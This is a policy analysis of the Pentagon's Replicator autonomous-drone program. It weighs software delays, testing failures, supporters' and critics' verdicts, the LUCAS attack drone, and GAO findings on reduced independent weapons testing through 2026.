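Replicator was trying to buy thousands of machines when coordinating a few dozen was still a research problem. In August 2025, the month of Replicator's deadline, Kumar told a Brookings Institution audience that the technology became much more complex above about 30 systems, though she did not explain why the threshold was 30. She said the technology was "not there yet" for groups of identical drones or for mixed ones. David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said on the same panel that getting aircraft, boats and undersea vehicles to work together was also still to come.

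The Journal reported that in Project Kahuna, a 2024 exercise in the Pacific, drones from different manufacturers connected by Anduril's software sometimes had trouble coordinating and carrying out tasks when they were out of the operator's sight. Over the distances of the Pacific, they would be out of sight most of the time.

The team also started late on software. Kumar said that when Hicks announced the goal of multiple thousands of systems, "we all went to hardware", and that she wished she had thought about software and data earlier. She said her boss, Doug Beck, had shown more foresight. The Pentagon put its main emphasis on software only in the second tranche, when about half of the 24 months had passed.

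Before developers could build much of the autonomy, they needed data. Allen said the Pentagon has enormous amounts of it, but it is scattered among many organizations. His team spent about six months, a quarter of Replicator's schedule, gathering test results, records from military units and projections about future wars into a few places where developers could use them. Kumar said another problem was that the services were buying the drones separately, while the software had to work for all of them. It was unclear who would own and maintain the software.

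I expect unready software explains only part of the missing deliveries. Allen's Army brigade used its Switchblades and reconnaissance drones in exercises without needing thousands of machines to coordinate. But Kumar said a lot of Replicator's resources went to data and software, which left less money for drones. She defended the choice by saying that thousands of pieces of hardware would not much help a commander who could not direct them all.

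### Is this just what testing looks like?

Kumar responded to the accidents by saying that the department was learning a lot and "blowing up some boats", and that this is what testing is. According to Defence Industry Europe, Anduril similarly said that it fails often and that the reported incidents were a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year.

This point has some merit, because a company that never crashes a prototype is probably not testing it very hard. We also can't judge much from a few crashes without knowing how many flights went well. Reuters could not find out how many Altius tests had failed. Anduril said the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours, but did not give the results of those flights.

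The defense is weaker when the military has already bought the product in bulk. William Hartung, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, told Responsible Statecraft that the real question was how to test new technologies adequately "before buying them in bulk". The BlackSea boat in the July collision was numbered GARC-096. If the Navy numbers its boats in order, it already had nearly a hundred of them, or soon would, while it was still discovering the collision problem. Software updates may fix that problem, but they can't give a small boat the range to cross more of the Pacific.

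Kumar's argument about deliberate bets is separate and, I think, stronger. If the Pentagon buys a few units of an unproven design and it fails, the loss is limited and the department learns something. This could justify choosing three systems that were unfinished or only concepts, but not buying hundreds of boats that, if the Journal's sources are right, were poorly suited to the Pacific.

The DOD Office of Inspector General examined that suitability question in its September 2025 evaluation of the first tranche. As of August 2026, the office had not released a redacted version, so its findings were not public.

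## How did supporters and critics read the result?

The Inspector General's findings are still secret, so people have judged Replicator on the public record and by the aims they care about most. Its organizers call it a success. Some allies think it was a good idea tried on too small a scale, or one held back by the Pentagon's own rules. Critics see it as a warning about buying weapons before anyone has shown that they work.

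### "Mission accomplished"

T.S. Allen, who had run Replicator 1, gave the most direct verdict. Ten days before the deadline, he told a Brookings Institution audience that hundreds of drones had been delivered and thousands were on contract, and he counted this as "a win and sort of mission accomplished". According to Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, he also said that the goal was on track when he left, so he wasn't claiming that the thousands had arrived. He thought Replicator had taken many units from "zero to one", meaning from no modern drones to some, which he saw as the ultimate goal. He conceded that the team probably hadn't chosen the perfect systems.

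Hicks and Sherman argue that Replicator "was never just about buying drones." They think it may have made returning to the old ways of buying harder than continuing with the new ones. They note that three-quarters of the 30-odd companies with contracts were not traditional defense contractors. They estimate that the spending law of July 2025 put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the capabilities Replicator 1 had bought.

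Doug Beck, who resigned as DIU's director in August 2025, told The Washington Times that his office's job was both to deliver weapons and to help the department "build the muscle" to do it again on a larger scale. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of weapons buying that November, and Beck welcomed it as the next step. Hegseth abolished the formal process for approving requirements, which Replicator's organizers had sped up with secure calls.

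Aditi Kumar's examples are smaller but easier to check. She told the Brookings Institution audience that because of Replicator, the department now has a process for helping small vendors with cybersecurity and a template for deciding what to classify while a weapon is still in development.

All this measures success against a different aim from the one Hicks told reporters to watch. A better cybersecurity process doesn't itself deliver drones. Allen, Hicks, Sherman, Beck and Kumar also all worked on Replicator, and much of their evidence for its influence is that the Pentagon bought more drones afterward. The war in Ukraine might have led any administration to do that. Hicks and Sherman themselves leave open whether the initiative had any discernible effect on business as usual.

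Supporters quote The Wall Street Journal's report that other Pentagon efforts were using Replicator's approach. But The Washington Times found that by November 2025 Hegseth appeared to have sidelined the steering group that had run the initiative. One former official told the paper that the Trump administration had at first treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" because it came from the Biden administration. Another said that the services bought fewer drones during the change of administration, so DIU had to buy some itself.

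If that is true, it helps excuse the shortfall but weakens the claim of lasting reform. Hicks had put the services in charge of buying so that new habits would last after she left.

### Right idea, too small

Senator Roger Wicker called Replicator "an opening move" in his April 2025 article, which Hicks and Sherman quote. He wanted to spend $5 billion a year on it, about ten times its budget. Allen thought land forces needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered. Kumar also wanted to spend far more on autonomous systems, though she thought the Pentagon could find much of the money by running its traditional programs more efficiently.

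William Greenwalt, an acquisition specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, was more worried about the rules than the budget. In *DOD's Replicator Program*, his October 2023 testimony to the House subcommittee, Greenwalt (2023) set out how long the normal process takes. Approving a requirement takes two to three years, getting it into a budget takes about three more, and choosing a company can take almost two. Only then does the company start building a production line, which takes another 18 to 24 months, as long as Hicks had allowed for the whole process. Greenwalt concluded that Replicator would "undoubtedly fail" unless the Pentagon took it outside the normal acquisition and budget rules.

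His prediction was partly right. He warned that the services might nominate complex technologies they wanted to develop rather than ones ready for production, which is close to what the Journal's sources later described. But he was too pessimistic about the early steps. He doubted that the Pentagon could shift existing money in time, yet Congress found a way to do it in March 2024, and the first systems reached troops nine months after the launch.

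The prediction is also hard to judge because Replicator was only partly outside the normal rules. The services bought systems through their own offices, but some used the flexible contracts that Greenwalt recommended. Allen called one type, the commercial solutions opening, the key tool for building the Navy's uncrewed fleet. Greenwalt could blame the shortfall on the normal rules that still applied, while Hicks could say the fast start showed how much was possible within them.

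More money or faster contracts would not have finished the software, though. Kumar said "the real challenge ended up being on the software side". Buying 1,000 boats doesn't help if 100 can't coordinate. A larger budget can pay for more engineers and tests, but it can't guarantee a solution by a given date.

This objection is strongest for large groups of machines. A soldier can fly a Ghost-X or fire a Switchblade without collaborative autonomy. Allen was talking about land forces, which mostly received systems like these. The case for spending ten times as much is therefore stronger for the Army's drones than for the Navy's boats.

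The Congressional Research Service reports a concern that Replicator could take funds from munitions and long-range anti-ship missiles for the Pacific. Greenwalt shared this concern. Hicks promised in 2023 not to take money from such weapons, but that promise was easier to keep at $500 million a year than it would be at $5 billion.

### A warning about buying first

Responsible Statecraft is the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint. An article in the magazine treats Replicator's problems as part of a wider pattern among new defense companies. It also cites an Army memo that rated a communications system from Anduril, Palantir and others "very high risk", partly because the Army could not control who saw what. The article concludes that the Pentagon should look harder at these companies' sales pitches before committing. Quincy Institute researcher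 William Hartung called Replicator's delays "totally predictable" and asked what strategy the new weapons were supposed to serve.

The Congressional Research Service is more neutral and never calls Replicator a failure. It says Congress might want to know whether the chosen systems could do the job in the Pacific, how many people the military would need to operate thousands of them, and whether the Pentagon would follow its own policy on autonomous weapons. It warns that the lack of information could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had "adequately analyzed" Replicator's capabilities and costs. It suggests that Congress could require regular reports or ask its auditors for a review.

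Hicks's team had given dozens of private briefings, so some members of Congress knew much more than the public did. But those briefings came from the people running the program and were not a substitute for an independent review.

Supporters reply that the military finds faults by fielding systems early. David Berger, the former Marine commandant, told a Brookings Institution audience that the military should quickly give "a 60% solution" to troops, who would then report what worked and what didn't. Greenwalt had made a similar argument in 2023. He thought the people using a drone should judge whether it was more useful than what they had before. He didn't want an outside test office to hold it to a fixed standard, because software is never finished.

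This argument works well for faults that show up in an exercise and that the maker can fix quickly. The Army brigade that used Replicator's drones returned with a list of such faults. The argument is weaker for faults that only an enemy would expose. Soldiers on exercise can learn that a battery drains too fast in the cold, but they probably won't learn how a radio link performs under Chinese jamming. User feedback also helps only if the buyer acts on it, and the Army reportedly kept an older Switchblade to avoid delay.

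Berger proposed a partial compromise in which the military would sometimes send a new system to its training centers before it goes to forward units. He wanted troops to be familiar with the equipment before they needed it, but this would also let the services find many of the faults at lower risk.

### The mine-resistant trucks

Supporters and critics can both cite the mine-resistant trucks that Robert Gates rushed to Iraq as a precedent. Hicks and Sherman write that casualties were about 75 percent lower among service members riding in them than among those in Humvees. The program worked even though testing overlapped with production, so requiring the military to always finish testing before buying in bulk would be too strict.

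But the trucks used only proven technologies, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, noted that the program also set minimal requirements. The trucks had to protect their crews from blasts, not recognize ships or coordinate with 30 other trucks. Testing during production can reveal how to improve a working design, but it is an expensive way to find out whether a design works at all. By that standard, it was reasonable to rush the Switchblade, which was vulnerable to jamming but had already been used by Ukrainian forces. It was not reasonable to rush the software for coordinating many machines, because nobody had yet shown that it could do the job.

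The truck program also gives some support to people who wanted a bigger Replicator. A former manager of the truck program credited its success to steady backing from the top and "an almost unlimited budget", and he doubted that most programs could have either. Replicator had about $1 billion, and Hicks left office seven months before the deadline.

The comparison with Gates's trucks casts doubt on the claim that Replicator changed how the Pentagon buys equipment. Gates delivered tens of thousands of trucks, and they saved lives, but Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that the trucks "did not herald a new normal for defense acquisition". It would be surprising if hundreds of drones had changed acquisition more. Hicks and Sherman respond that lasting change needs supporters in many offices, which is one reason they spread the work across the services.

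### After the deadline

The Pentagon's move of Replicator 1 to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is weak evidence for either side. Responsible Statecraft says the initiative's problems led to the move, and that the new group was supposed to achieve its goals within two years. Some sources told The Washington Times that leaving DIU had always been the plan. Others feared that Replicator would become less accessible to the other services under Special Operations Command, though it was meant to show all of them how to buy quickly.

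Hegseth had already gone further with small drones. On 10 July 2025, seven weeks before the deadline, he issued a memo called "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance". It reclassified small drones as expendable supplies and let some commanders buy their own, according to *LUCAS*, an article in a defense acquisition newsletter. The administration's "drone dominance" program, which 1News (2026) describes as building on Replicator, now aims for 340,000 drones by early 2028. That is 170 times 2,000, the lowest number that would meet Replicator's goal of "multiple thousands". The Army separately said in November 2025 that it wanted at least a million drones within two to three years.

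Wicker and Allen can fairly say that the Pentagon came to share their view of the scale. Hicks and Sherman say they are confident that Replicator helped lay the foundation. But these numbers are targets, as "multiple thousands" was in 2023, and we can't tell from them how many drones will arrive or how well they will work.

### Was LUCAS a Replicator drone?

Supporters' best example was LUCAS, the American copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone. US forces first used it in combat on 28 February 2026, alongside Tomahawk cruise missiles, in strikes on Iran, according to Small Wars Journal's *Shahed vs Clone* (2026). The Pentagon had unveiled it only about eight months earlier. TechSpot's summary of an April 2026 Wall Street Journal article puts its price at $10,000 to $55,000, compared with at least $2 million for a Tomahawk. By mid-March, the Pentagon was planning to mass-produce it, according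 to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026).

LUCAS has a link to Replicator, though the Pentagon has not publicly confirmed that it was part of the initiative. The most detailed account of its origins comes from Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had advised Hicks on Replicator before its launch. He told Altman (2026), in *How America's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An "Indispensable" Weapon*, that the idea reached him in May 2024. He and his colleagues persuaded Hicks that it was worth the risk, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

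But Horowitz mentioned Replicator only as another project that his office had promoted. He gave most of the credit to Alex Lovett of the Pentagon's research office, to Central Command, and to the manufacturer, SpektreWorks. He said LUCAS was not yet in the field when Biden left office, and that the Trump team deserved credit for finishing the job.

TechSpot goes further, tracing LUCAS to a Biden administration effort meant to give troops thousands of autonomous weapons by August 2024. That effort must be Replicator, whose deadline was actually August 2025. TechSpot also says officials controversially picked LUCAS over more mature systems while it was still a mock-up.

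If so, LUCAS may have been one of the three unfinished or purely conceptual systems in the Journal's September 2025 article. In that case, a choice that critics called careless would have produced the best-known weapon connected with Replicator.

Hicks and Sherman put a photograph of LUCAS drones at the top of their history but never say that Replicator paid for the drones. Most likely, Replicator helped start LUCAS and other offices finished it. Either way, LUCAS isn't evidence that Replicator met its August 2025 goal, because nobody has reported that any of the drones reached troops by then.

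LUCAS supports the claim that the Pentagon can move quickly. It went from Horowitz's desk to combat in 21 months, within the 24 that Hicks had allowed for Replicator. It also supports the view that the rules or the scale were to blame. TechSpot reports that current and former officials credited Hegseth's decision to scrap the old requirements process, and that the Pentagon has chosen five manufacturers, each set up to make about 300 drones a month. Together, they could build 2,000 in about six weeks.

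Critics can answer that LUCAS is more like the mine-resistant trucks than the rest of Replicator. It copies a design that Iran and Russia had already used in war, and one drone can hit a target without coordinating with others. Iran was also a fairly easy test. Its air defenses were already damaged, and an electronic warfare expert told the Journal that there was no meaningful GPS jamming. Military officials expect such jamming in a war with China.

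Little is known about how well LUCAS performed, either. Senior defense officials said it contributed to an 83 percent drop in Iranian drone attacks over the first few days of the war. To Vima, a Greek newspaper that republished the Journal's article, notes that the data are limited, and LUCAS was only one of the weapons in use. Horowitz has argued for weapons of this kind for years, but he told Altman that LUCAS is "pretty easy to shoot down" and that every weapon should be tested to prove it works reliably.

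Forces in the Pacific are also still waiting for drones. According to TechSpot, the Marine Corps had ordered about 6,000 LUCAS drones for the region, but the Pentagon sent them to the Middle East when the war began.

### Who will test the next ones?

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would both buy autonomous systems and use them in operations. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants to establish it by 1 October 2027 and needs legislation from Congress first. DIU's director, Owen West, is leading the preparations with a senior Navy SEAL.

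Replicator's supporters can say the new command makes the kind of work they started permanent. But the plan is closer to Greenwalt's advice than to Hicks's approach. Hicks left purchases with the services so that they would change their own habits, whereas Hegseth plans to give a separate command "service-like authorities".

In June 2026, a GAO review of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing gave critics some support. Hegseth had ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, according to Military Times. It had recovered to 45 by January 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in one year. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's main fast-track routes.

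GAO concluded that these cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". It did not identify a case where this had happened, and some programs had left the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had canceled them.

The finding doesn't directly cover Replicator. GAO looked at major weapons programs, fast-track projects and classified programs, and did not mention the initiative in its letter to Congress. Some of Replicator's purchases may have fallen into one of those groups, but there is no public record of this. Hegseth ordered the cuts three months before the deadline, so they can't explain poor choices that officials made in 2023 and 2024. The cuts matter more for the much larger numbers of drones the Pentagon is buying now. Hegseth openly acknowledged the trade-off in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to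 decrease operational risk."

In December 2025, GAO recommended an approach that combined ideas from both sides. Testers would help plan a purchase from the start, test the weapon repeatedly as its design changed, and keep collecting comments from its users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. Carrying them out would probably take more testers, but the independent testing office has little more than a third of the positions it had before the cuts.
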